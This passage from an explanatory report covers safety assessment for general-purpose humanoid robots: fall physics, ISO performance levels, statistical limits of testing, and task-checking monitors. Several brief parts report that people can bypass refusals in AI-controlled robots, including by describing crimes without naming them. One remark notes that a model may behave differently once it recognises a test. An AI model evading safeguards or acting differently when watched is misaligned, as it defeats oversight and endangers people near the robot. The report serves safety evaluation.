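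The researchers concluded that none of the four chatbots was safe for general-purpose autonomous operation on a robot, and suggested validating robots for particular operating domains instead. The study, later published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, also calls for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine, according to Lindahl's (2025) summary for Carnegie Mellon University. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can bypass the safeguards on AI-controlled robots, so a certificate could not rest on a model's refusals alone.

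### Sorting requests to the example robot

The humanoid's assessor can collect dangerous requests from customer enquiries, trials and accident reports, then ask up to three questions about each. Does the requester intend a crime? If not, does the manual forbid the job? If not, does the requester believe something false? If all three answers are no, the requester has probably been careless.

Whether an instruction counts as misuse depends on the circumstances as well as the wording. Suppose a grandmother keeps her walking frame outside her bedroom, and the owner tells the robot to put it in a cupboard.

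| Kind of request | Why the owner makes it | What the assessor owes |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | The owner wants to vacuum the hall and forgets that she will need the frame when she wakes up | A full assessment, as for intended use |
| Mistaken | The owner thinks she is away for the weekend | A full assessment, including which facts the robot should check |
| Forbidden by the manual | She is sitting in the hall, and the owner ignores the rule against using the robot near anyone who needs help to step aside | An assessment that assumes some owners will break the rule |
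| Criminal | The owner wants to stop her leaving the house | Protection against cyber threats and, although the second draft does not require it, a test of refusals |

In all four cases, the robot hears the same sentence and the likely harm is that she gets up without her walking frame and falls, so the assessor has to estimate the severity only once. The maker could address all four by programming the robot to leave walking aids alone unless the person who uses them agrees. The robot would have to recognise both the frame and its user, but it would not have to guess the owner's motives.

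Careless requests will probably be the most common, and a warning in the manual is not enough to deal with them.

For mistaken requests, the assessor should list what the robot accepts without checking, such as that a pan is cold or that a bottle contains water. The maker can then decide which of these assumptions the robot must check with its own sensors, and when it should stop and ask. Azeem and colleagues give an industrial example in which a misstated instruction leads a robot to contaminate food-processing machinery.

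When the manual forbids a request, the assessor first estimates the risk as if the rule were not there. If the risk is too high, the maker has to build the rule into the robot, make the job safer or remove the skill. The same approach suits a factory robot taken home, since ISO expects designers to consider what could happen when people use professional machines in non-professional settings.

For criminal requests, the assessor should test the version of the AI model that the robot will run. The test should describe acts in plain words without naming the crime, because some of the 2023 chatbots failed on such descriptions. It should also include harmless requests, to measure how often the robot refuses them. A model that refused all 31 harmful tasks in a test like Azeem and colleagues' could still have a true failure rate as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1%, it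 would have to refuse about 300 requests in a row, all similar to those that criminals actually make.

Checking how much harm the robot could do if a refusal failed is more useful than estimating how likely each crime is, so the assessor can skip that estimate. A maximum payload of 10 kg and a maximum hand speed of 0.5 m/s limit what the robot can do to a person, whatever the owner's motive.

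## Estimating risk when nobody knows how the robot will be used

Limiting payload and hand speed does not reduce the robot's own weight. A 66 kg humanoid can fall on someone during any job, even a harmless one like watering plants, so its maker has to estimate that risk before knowing what jobs the robot will do.

Severity is the easiest element of risk in ISO 12100 to estimate without a stated use, because the robot's mass, height and strength are the same in every job. The likelihood of a fall depends partly on the machine and partly on its surroundings. The maker can measure how often a balance sensor fails, but not how often an owner's dog will run between the robot's legs. How often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid harm depend almost entirely on where the robot works and who is nearby.

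### Calculating severity from the machine

A robot may be more dangerous in one mode than in another, and the designer has to base the risk estimate on the most dangerous one. Memmesheimer and colleagues drove a park-cleaning robot into measuring devices that give way like human tissue. In autonomous mode, its target speed was 0.3 m/s. Under remote control, it drove faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. If a maker's staff sometimes steer a humanoid remotely, the estimate has to cover that mode too.

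A calculation based on the robot's body gives only a minimum for the worst case, because the objects a robot handles or knocks over can cause harm that its weight and speed do not predict. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that a robot collecting rubbish in a park could push over a charcoal grill and scatter the embers.

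A fall requires no other object, so the designer can work out its severity from the robot's height and mass.

### The fall of the example robot

The simplest model treats the humanoid as a rigid, uniform rod, 1.63 m long, that topples from rest. It pivots at the feet without slipping, and it does not take a step or put out an arm. As its centre of mass drops by about 0.8 m, it releases the 530 J calculated earlier, all of which goes into rotation. A rod of mass m and length L that turns about one end has a moment of inertia of mL²/3, so its angular speed ω on reaching the floor follows from

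mg × L/2 = ½ × (mL²/3) × ω².

The top of the rod moves at ωL, which gives

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 m/s.

That is about 25 km/h, the speed an object reaches after falling 2.4 m. The mass cancels out, so a lighter robot of the same height would land just as fast but with less energy. The top of the rod hits like a separate object with a third of the robot's mass, or 22 kg.

A toddler sitting on the floor near the end of the robot's reach would be hit at close to full speed. The robot would hit a standing toddler earlier in its fall. For a child 85 cm tall standing 1 m from the robot's feet, the same model gives an impact speed of 3.3 m/s, when the robot has gained about 190 J of energy.

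A real robot's fall can be milder or more severe than a rod's. In the IEEE study group's report, Mike Oitzman, Aaron Prather and Robert Little expect a humanoid to "tumble or slump" after a catastrophic failure, and a robot whose knees fold would land more slowly. But a robot that trips while walking at 1 m/s starts the fall with an extra 33 J of kinetic energy, and one carrying a 10 kg carton may drop that too. The rod is a reasonable model of a bad fall, but it does not give an upper limit.

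The published injury data allow only indirect comparisons, because the experiments did not involve a humanoid falling on a person. The 2024 paper *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* tested impacts on pigs' feet as a substitute for human hands and found no visible injury in most cases at 0.25 m/s. The top of the falling humanoid would be moving about 28 times as fast.

*Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes earlier tests in which a 200 kg mobile robot hit a child dummy fixed to a wall. At 6 km/h, the higher of the two test speeds, the robot had about 280 J of kinetic energy, just over half of what the humanoid releases in a fall.

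Fraunhofer IPA's collision tests of the Unitree G1 allow a rough estimate of the force. By the scaling rule used earlier for walking speeds, a 22 kg object moving at 6.9 m/s would produce 530 × 6.9 × √(22/35) ≈ 2,900 N, about 13 times the 220 N pain threshold for an adult's abdomen. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the speed tested, and it applies to an abdomen, which is softer than a skull.

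Injury depends on more than the energy of an impact. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* notes that kinetic energy is a better guide to injury than to pain, but that the severity of head injuries may depend on how fast the body absorbs the energy. The contact area also matters. In fall tests of a humanoid called PM01, reported in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), the pressure exceeded 10 MPa over 675 cm² of the robot's surface, or over 143 cm² when the robot was fitted with soft protectors. These tests measured the load on the robot, so they do not show how badly it would injure a person it fell on.

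A glancing blow can also be serious if it knocks somebody over. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an analysis that predicted severe head injuries when a person fell to the ground after the first impact. This matters most for elderly people, who may fall after only a light push.

None of this gives a probability of death, but the designer can identify the most severe realistic harm without one. If a 66 kg robot falls on a person's head, that harm is death or permanent injury.

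### How the setting changes the performance level

The robot needs a safety function that stops it from falling on people, and the maker has to decide how reliable that function must be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, grades reliability in performance levels from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). The second draft of the revised ISO 12100 has a new annex that explains how the risk assessment provides the input for deciding how reliable a safety function must be.

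The assessor finds the required level from a risk graph by judging whether the likely injury is slight, or serious and irreversible; whether people are exposed rarely and briefly, or often; and whether they can avoid the harm. As a guide, exposure counts as frequent if it happens more than once every 15 minutes or takes up more than a twentieth of the operating time.

| Injury | Rare exposure, avoidable | Rare exposure, hardly avoidable | Frequent exposure, avoidable | Frequent exposure, hardly avoidable |
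|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | a | b | b | c |
| Serious or fatal | c | d | d | e |

Level c allows one to three dangerous failures of the safety function per million hours. Level d allows one every one to ten million hours, and level e is ten times stricter than d. If the maker sells 1,000 robots that each run for 2,000 hours a year, level c would allow up to six dangerous failures a year across the fleet, while level e would allow at most one every five years. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because people are not always within range.

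How well people can avoid a falling robot depends partly on how long it takes to fall. A rigid rod of the robot's height, starting from rest at a 5° lean, reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds. An alert adult facing the robot could step away in that time, but a toddler or someone with their back turned could not.

| Setting | Exposure | Avoidance | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory, where a trained technician enters twice a shift for two minutes | Rare: less than 1% of the time | Possible: the technician watches the robot and keeps clear | c |
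| Shop after closing, with briefed staff working nearby | Frequent | Possible: staff know that the robot can fall, and have room to step back | d |
| Shop open to customers | Frequent | Hardly possible: customers turn their backs to look at the shelves | e |
| Home with a toddler | Frequent: the child may be in the room for most of the day | Hardly possible: the child does not recognise the danger | e |

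All four rows have the same hardware and severity. Letting customers into the shop is enough to raise the requirement from d to e, which makes the permitted failure rate ten times lower.

*Beyond human imitation*, an article by Universal Robots' chief technology officer, David Brandt, reaches similar levels through different reasoning. Brandt assumes that people are often close to the robot and often cannot get out of the way if it falls. In controlled places with protective footwear, no children and no stairs, he accepts that the injury may be slight, which gives level c. Everywhere else, his assumptions give level e.

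Universal Robots makes robot arms, and the article argues against humanoids, so the company has a commercial interest in strict requirements. But its level c looks lenient for the example robot, because protective footwear doesn't protect someone whose head is hit by a 66 kg machine. If the injury counts as serious and the other two answers stay the same, the robot needs level e even in a factory where all the workers are trained, unless a fence keeps them away.

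ISO 13849-1 lets an assessor lower the result by one level if there is good reason to think the hazardous event is unlikely. Such a reason is hard to find for a new robot, because a clean accident record is not enough under ISO 12100.

A maker who does not know the setting should therefore use the least favourable answers the operating domain allows. If the domain includes only briefed adults who have room to step back, the answer is d. If it includes "homes", the answer is e, and the maker cannot lower it by assuming most homes have no toddler.

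Engineers normally show by calculation that a function reaches its required safety level, combining the failure rates of components with the benefits of duplicate circuits and self-checks. This works well for a relay or an emergency-stop button. A learned balance controller is harder to assess because it can fail even when every component works, and no catalogue lists how often a neural network misplaces a robot's foot. The maker may have to rely on tests instead.

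### What failure-free tests can prove

Suppose the maker runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. The approximation is good except when n is small. *Physical AI* gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

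Most studies of robot performance use about 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025). That may be enough to show that a robot can usually do a task, but it is very weak evidence of safety, since a robot that succeeds in all 40 trials could still fail 7% of the time.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a robot falls less than once in a million hours, the maker needs 3 million hours without a fall. Running day and night, one robot would take 342 years, and a hundred robots would take nearly three and a half. A single fall would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. Showing a failure rate below the upper limit of level e, once in ten million hours, would require 30 million failure-free hours.

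These figures assume one kind of failure under one set of conditions. A general-purpose robot also has to work with different objects in different places. Ten skills, ten kinds of object and ten settings make 1,000 combinations, which is very few for a household. To bound the failure rate at 1% for each combination, the maker needs 300 trials without a failure, or 300,000 in total. AutoEval, an automated test station described in *Physical AI*, completes about 850 trials a day of opening and closing a drawer. At that pace, 300,000 trials would take almost a year, and most household jobs take longer to reset than a drawer.

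Even 300,000 trials without a failure, 300 for each combination, would not show that all 1,000 combinations have failure rates below 1%. If every combination failed 1% of the time, about 49 would still get through 300 trials without a failure by chance. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, the maker would need nearly 1,000 trials of each without a failure, or close to a million altogether.

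The maker also has to count independent trials correctly. *Physical AI* warns that trials may be related because they share a test site, an operator or a continuous run, and that an episode with 1,000 steps is still one trial. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting the objects instead of the attempts. If a robot picks up each of 30 cups 100 times without dropping one, it has 3,000 clean trials with those cups. For the claim that it can handle a new cup, it has 30, and the bound is about 10%. (Clean trials are also worth less if the robot's AI model can recognise a test and behaves differently in ordinary use.)

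Even a 1% bound may not be good enough. A robot that handles hot pans ten times a week and spills one time in a hundred would spill about once every ten weeks. For such a job, the maker needs either far more trials or a protective measure that works when the robot makes a mistake.

### When owners use the robot differently

A bound on the failure rate applies to the mix of tasks the maker tested. Suppose the maker runs 3,000 trials without a failure, with tasks in the proportions it expects in real homes. In 2,970 trials the robot carries laundry, tidies shelves or does similar jobs, and in 30 it carries hot drinks. The bound for the whole mix is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

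Then an owner with a bad back starts using the robot mainly to bring tea, so that hot drinks make up half of its work. Thirty trials without a failure bound the failure rate for hot drinks at only about 10%, so the overall bound rises to about 5%. That is 50 times higher than before, even though the robot has not changed and the statistics were correct.

The original test could not have revealed the problem. Drinks made up only 1% of the trials, so even if the robot spilled one drink in ten, the failure rate across all trials would have been only 0.1%.

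The maker can reduce this difficulty by recording a separate bound for each task. It can then recalculate the total for any mix of tasks, including when an owner uses the robot only for the least tested one. The separate bounds also show where more trials would help. Another 270 laundry trials without a failure would make almost no difference, but the same number with hot drinks would lower the bound for that task to 1% and the bound for the tea-drinking owner to about 0.5%.

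Separate bounds work only for tasks the maker has tested. If the manual doesn't limit the robot to a fixed list of tasks, owners will find some the maker never tested, and for these the upper bound is 100%.

### Stopping rules

Because real trials are slow, researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. Much of this work concerns policies, the learned programs that turn camera images and joint readings into movements. Researchers often want to know whether one policy is better than another.

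Measuring how often a robot succeeds can take many trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, notes that ten trials of a task leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. According to *Physical AI*, researchers need about 356 trials of each policy to distinguish one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time.

An evaluator comparing two policies would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. With an ordinary statistical test, checking the result after every trial and stopping when it looks favourable makes false conclusions more likely. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a method that avoids this problem. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a false result, such as 5%. STEP spreads that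 chance evenly over all the possible stopping points and calculates in advance how large a lead one policy needs at each. The evaluator can then check after every pair of trials, one with each policy, and stop when the lead is large enough.

Snyder and colleagues tried the method on real robots. In some cases they compared two policies, and in others they compared one policy under two sets of conditions.

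| Comparison | Success rates | Trials on each side before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel after shorter or longer training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill with an unfamiliar or a familiar towel and mug | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate with distracting objects present more or less often | 59% and 68% | No decision after 100 |

The researchers had run 50 trials on each side for the towel and the spill, so more than half of them were unnecessary. For the carrot test, they estimated that a reliable answer would need a limit of about 500 trials, if the true rates matched the observed ones. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than other methods that allow early stopping.

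This is useful for a maker choosing between two balance controllers, but it doesn't establish that either is safe, because the robot may still fall too often with the better one. The maker also can't finish a failure-free demonstration early, since showing a failure rate below 1% takes 300 clean trials. Stopping early saves time only when the robot fails.

Graded scores can reduce the number of trials further. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that establishing a difference takes 80 trials with pass-or-fail results but took 18 with a continuous score. For falls, a tester could record how far the robot leans in each trial instead of only whether it falls. A robot that keeps coming within a degree of tipping over is concerning even if it has never fallen. But the score is informative only if near misses and real falls have the same causes, and a cracked ankle joint may cause a fall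 without any near misses beforehand.

### Imperfect simulators

Simulated trials are cheap, and they can test a robot near a toddler without putting a child at risk. But a simulator may be wrong about friction, lighting or the way objects touch. Badithela and colleagues developed SureSim, a method that uses a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones.

The evaluator runs some trials twice, once on the real robot and once in a matching simulation, and then runs many more in simulation only. In its simpler version, the method estimates real performance as

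average simulated score + average difference between real and simulated scores in the pairs.

For example, if the robot scores 80% in simulation but averages 10 points lower in reality across the pairs, the estimate is 70%. SureSim also calculates a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of pairs.

The researchers tested the method with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval for its average score was 16 percentage points wide, compared with 18.7 points for the real trials alone. By their measure of savings, narrowing the interval that much with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more hardware effort. For a second policy, tested with 2,100 extra simulations, the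 savings were just over 20%.

The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for the second policy. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position for the second policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not help. Running more simulations could not fix this, because the uncertainty in the correction comes from the real trials.

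A 25% reduction would help a maker who needs 300,000 trials, but 225,000 would remain. SureSim also estimates average performance, and an interval 16 percentage points wide is too wide to establish that a failure happens less than once in a thousand attempts. If a robot drops a hot pan once in a thousand attempts, there is a 94% chance that it will drop none in 60 real trials. The evaluator would then have no direct evidence of whether the simulator represents such accidents correctly.

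### Testing robots in generated video

Building a conventional simulation of every kitchen would take too long, so Google DeepMind tried using its video model Veo 2 instead, after training it further on recordings of robots. The model takes an image of a scene and a series of planned arm positions, and generates what the robot's four cameras would see. The robot's policy uses those images to choose its next movements, and the process repeats for eight seconds. A person then judges whether the robot succeeded.

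*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares this system's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. A maker could therefore use it to choose the best version, but could not treat its predicted failure rate as the real one.

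The researchers also edited the starting images to add things absent from the policy's training data. For the best version of the policy, the simulator correctly predicted that having to pick up an unfamiliar object would hurt performance most, a changed background less, and extra objects on the table least. The videos also showed why the robot failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

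The most useful part of the study for safety was a search for dangerous behaviour. An AI model generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, and the researchers ran the policy in them. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. When the researchers repeated these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

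This is good evidence that a maker can use the simulator to find real hazards without knowing how often they will occur. It is much weaker evidence that a robot is safe when the simulator finds no hazards. Simulated contact with small objects was still unreliable, and in one video an object suddenly appeared beside the gripper. Eight seconds is also too short to show many household accidents, such as a child reaching the handle of a pan that the robot put down safely a minute earlier.

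Newer simulators predict success rates more closely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested one on six general-purpose policies, with 90 matched sessions for each. GPT-5 judged the generated videos, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983. But this correlation is between six averages, so a simulator could predict all six correctly and still miss a one-in-a-thousand session in which somebody gets hurt. An automatic judge also adds errors, since it cannot detect a force that leaves no visible trace in the video.

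The maker of the example humanoid could use generated scenes to search for dangerous situations, then run real trials of only the worst ones. Memmesheimer and colleagues show how to run such trials without endangering anyone. They represented a standing five-year-old with a cloth-covered cylinder and cone, together 1 m tall, and a squatting one with a shorter, wider cylinder. They also used a chrome pipe to represent the leg of a charcoal grill. The park robot's camera detected the test objects in most cases, but it missed the grill leg in at least one test. The maker could use such objects to test whether its robot detects a child and stops in time, but it can learn how often a real child will run up behind the robot only from homes where the robot is in use.

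## Choosing protective measures that hold for any task

A maker that can't estimate how often a child will run up behind the robot can still choose measures that work whenever one does. ISO 12100's order applies, from safe design through safeguards to information for use, but the maker of a general-purpose robot also has to ask whether each measure works when nobody knows the task. Padding on an arm works whatever the hand is carrying. A fence works for most tasks, provided nobody has to be inside it. A rule against carrying hot liquids past children works only if a person or some software recognises both the liquid and the child.

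### Measures built into the body

The maker can reduce the robot's mass, cover its hard shell with soft material, close the gaps at its elbows and fingers, and cap the speed and force of its motors. Prather and Keller also suggest a low centre of gravity and air bags. These measures hold for every task because they don't depend on what the robot is doing or why.

Changes to a robot's body, such as making it lighter, are better suited to limiting harm from bumps and squeezes than from falls, since a lighter robot would still fall just as fast. Industrial robotics already has an established method of setting limits for bumps and squeezes.

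### How contact limits work

The method first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. ISO moved it into ISO 10218-2 in 2025, as Hartmann and colleagues describe. The standard now lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, and integrators must measure forces and pressures when a robot application relies on these limits.

Many of the limits come from a University of Mainz study that recorded the point at which slow pressure began to hurt each of 100 healthy adults. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO doubles the limits for brief blows, except on the skull, forehead and face.

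To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the assessor treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R and moves at speed v. The body part has an effective mass m_H and is at rest, and its tissue is a spring of stiffness k. When the spring is most compressed, both masses are moving together, and the energy stored in the tissue is

½ × [m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)] × v².

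A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within the limit:

v = (F/√k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

For the skull and forehead, ISO's values are a force of 130 N, a stiffness of 150 N/mm and an effective mass of 4.4 kg, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). ISO estimates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its load. That gives 33 kg for the example humanoid with empty hands, so

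v = (130/√150,000) × √(1/33 + 1/4.4) ≈ 0.17 m/s.

At that speed, the robot takes about half a minute to cross a 5 m room. The walking limit of 0.3 m/s suggested earlier came from collision tests on the abdomen and is nearly twice the limit for the forehead. The suggested hand speed of 0.5 m/s is also too high, since even an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg could move at only 0.22 m/s.

The speed limit hardly depends on the robot's mass, because a head is much lighter than the robot. Halving the robot's effective mass to 16.5 kg raises the limit only to 0.18 m/s. A cover as soft as the tissue it touches would help more, because it would halve the combined stiffness and raise the limit to 0.24 m/s.

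If the head is against a wall, it cannot recoil, so the term 1/m_H disappears and the limit drops to 0.06 m/s. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* recommends this stricter calculation for trapped body parts and warns that ISO's formula may underestimate the risk to them.

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to a humanoid. ISO wrote the method for robot arms on stable bases and for people who deliberately work with them. Prather and Keller consider the limits for contact with humanoids "completely unknown" and warn against applying the existing ones to chance collisions with bystanders. The Mainz volunteers were also adults, so their pain thresholds are a poor guide to a toddler's.

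### Knives and hot pans

Contact limits assume that the robot touches people with its own body or a blunt object. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, and the usual force limits assume an area of no more than 1 cm². If the robot holds a knife with a 1 mm² tip, the permitted speed falls to a hundredth or less, which is below 2 mm/s. No kitchen robot could work at that speed, and a pain limit for blunt pressure gives little information about cuts.

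Limiting a robot's force does not make a hot pan safe, because the pan can burn someone's arm with a light touch and hot oil can spill without the robot touching anyone. ISO 10218-2 refers to a separate standard for hot surfaces, but integrators can apply it only once they know the robot will handle something hot.

The robot also has to be strong enough to be useful. Lifting 10 kg takes at least 98 N, which is three-quarters of the force limit for the forehead. A maker could reduce the payload to gain some margin, but a weak robot could still injure someone if it were holding a knife.

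### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Most safeguards work by stopping the machine. When somebody opens the gate to the box-stacking arm, switches disconnect the arm's motors, and it stays still without any help from software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, written by researchers at Siemens, cites such an emergency stop with a calculated rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours, less than a tenth of the maximum that performance level e allows.

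The same switches would make a walking humanoid fall, because its safe state is standing balanced, which requires power, sensors and working software.

The Siemens researchers put a Unitree G1 in a small work cell to find out how much of the usual safety equipment still works. They fitted a light curtain across the open side, an emergency-stop button and a safety controller that sends the stop signal by radio. Established methods can assess everything that happens before the signal leaves the controller, and equipment of this type can reach performance level e. The robot's response to the signal has no performance level, because nobody has established how often its balance software fails, and its onboard computer has no safety rating.

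In 12 tests, the researchers interrupted the radio link, and each time the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials without a fall are still compatible with falls in up to 22% of stops. A robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step before it can stand still, and braking too hard can knock it over.

Researchers are therefore working on stops that account for what the robot is doing. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a neural network to predict, from the robot's current position and movement, whether an emergency stop would succeed. The robot can then avoid movements it could not safely interrupt.

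*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a check when somebody presses the stop button. The software first estimates whether the robot can still stop upright, because forcing it to do so during a fast run or a sharp turn may be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way. In simulation, a G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions, all from movements outside its training. When the software predicted success, it was right 99.78% of the time.

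If somebody stops the robot once every eight hours, level d would allow about one dangerous failure in 125,000 stops, while a 3.6% failure rate is one in 28. Everyday walking should be easier to stop than these movements, and a failed stop hurts somebody only if they are within range, but the gap is still very large.

A robot could also crouch before it switches off. Prather and Keller propose a test in which a curled-up position counts as a safe final state. If crouching lowers the top of the example robot to 0.9 m, a fall releases about 290 J instead of 530 J and reaches 0.9 m instead of 1.63 m. But the robot has to keep its balance on the way down, so crouching is more useful when a person is approaching than when the robot has already tripped.

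Prather and Keller don't expect any method to prevent every fall. They also doubt that failures per hour measure balance well, and recommend standard tests of how often a robot keeps its balance under specified disturbances. When they wrote in 2025, no standards body had published such tests for humanoids.

### Keeping people at a distance

If the robot might fall, the obvious precaution is to keep people out of its way. ISO 13855 gives a formula for how far a light curtain must be from the danger:

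S = K × T + C,

where K is a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, T is the time the whole system takes to stop, and C is an allowance for how far somebody can reach before the curtain detects them.

The Siemens researchers put T at about 1.1 seconds, most of it the robot's own stopping time. If the radio signal takes the maximum time allowed, T rises to nearly 1.3 seconds. With a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, C is 0.13 m and S is about 2.2 m. A humanoid walking towards the person at 1 m/s could cover another 1.3 m before it stops. To ensure that it stops before anyone is close enough for it to fall on them, the maker must also add the robot's height of 1.63 m. The total is then about 5 m, which few kitchens have room for.

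The distance gives the robot time to stop, but the robot could still fall on somebody who keeps walking towards it. For robots that share a space with people, Prather and Keller describe a zone whose radius equals the robot's height and which stretches in the direction it is moving. When somebody enters the zone, the robot puts both feet on the ground and stays practically motionless, in a posture that would make it fall away from the person if the power failed. They offer this as an illustration, not a proposed requirement. It is unclear which way the robot should lean when there are people on both sides.

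Without a fence or curtain, the robot has to detect people itself. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes proposals to switch between methods, so that a robot keeps its distance while people are far away and obeys contact limits when they come close. The robot would then not have to move as slowly as 0.17 m/s in an empty room, but it would be moving fast if it failed to detect someone. The Siemens researchers fitted their G1 with a laser sensor that stops it in front of obstacles. They did not count the sensor as a protective measure in their safety assessment because they had not established how reliable it was.

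### Checking each task as it arrives

None of the measures described so far would stop a robot from mixing bleach with ammonia. Preventing dangers like this requires a check on the task itself, before the robot starts or while it works. The check may then allow the task, refuse it or refer it to a person.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, SafeGate, which uses ISO 12100's definitions of hazard, hazardous situation and harm. The paper defines a command as safe if carrying it out never exposes a person to a foreseeable hazard.

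SafeGate first gives a language model the command and descriptions of the room, the user and the robot. The model looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that the result of the task might create later. It also lists missing information. The system then matches each hazard to a library of human-written templates that specify how to prevent it.

Fixed rules make the decision. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard is unpreventable. It asks the user if critical information is missing, or if no template covers the hazard. Otherwise it authorises the command and combines the templates into a "task safety contract", which has three parts. For carrying a pan of hot oil, a contract might contain:

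- **An invariant**, which must always be true: nobody is within 1 m of the pan.
- **A guard**, which must be true before a particular action: the worktop is clear before the robot puts the pan down.
- **An abort condition**, which stops the task: the pan tilts by more than 10°.

SafeGate checks the robot's plan against the contract step by step before the robot moves, then checks again before and after each action. If the robot breaks the contract, SafeGate halts it and blocks all further actions. Halting is reasonable for a robot arm, but a humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil may have to put it down first, so its contract would also need to specify how to stop.

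Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 written commands, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 safe and 47 ambiguous. They compared SafeGate, which used GPT-4o, with two language models working alone and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check commands against constraints but cannot ask questions.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands on which it asked |
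|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate did best on the clear cases. An owner who gave it 20 safe commands a day would get an unnecessary question or refusal once or twice a day, compared with about ten times for GPT-4o alone. SafeGate did worst of the three language-model systems on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask a question. The researchers argue that SafeGate could resolve some of these commands by reasoning, but a robot that guesses what is in an unlabelled bottle may be wrong.

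Obi and colleagues also ran 30 hazardous scenarios in a simulated home. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard allowed 28. The test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score. The evidence for the contracts is the weakest, because the team tried them on a real robot and found them useful but reported no figures.

SafeGate's handling of unfamiliar hazards is a problem for home use. If no template fits, the system prompts the user to create one, so the user writes part of the robot's risk assessment. A factory's safety engineer could do this, but a parent who wants the kitchen cleaned may not have the training.

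Relying on a robot to ask people for help also has drawbacks. A robot that is confident but wrong won't ask, and Sinha and colleagues warn that one that asks too often can overwhelm its supervisors, cause delays and lose much of the benefit of autonomy.

### Whether a monitor can know enough

Sinha and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A monitor that protects a robot capable of many tasks may have to be a "safety generalist", able to recognize the dangers in all of them. If such software existed, the maker could presumably use it to plan the robot's work in the first place. Otherwise, the monitor will miss many of the same dangers as the planner.

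SafeGate's rules are fixed and predictable, but they act only on the hazards and unknowns listed in the language model's output. If a danger is missing from that output, no rule applies and the system authorises the command. Monitoring is also limited by the robot's sensors. As Sinha and colleagues point out, a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect that milk has gone off, and no monitor can make up for that.

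A monitor's job is easier than a planner's in some respects. It can recognise that a pan is too close to a child without being able to cook, and it can err on the side of caution. The maker can also narrow the job. If the robot may touch only one mild detergent, the monitor has to recognise only that bottle, which takes no knowledge of chemistry. This works well where the operating domain is restrictive, but not for a robot whose maker has promised that it will do everything.

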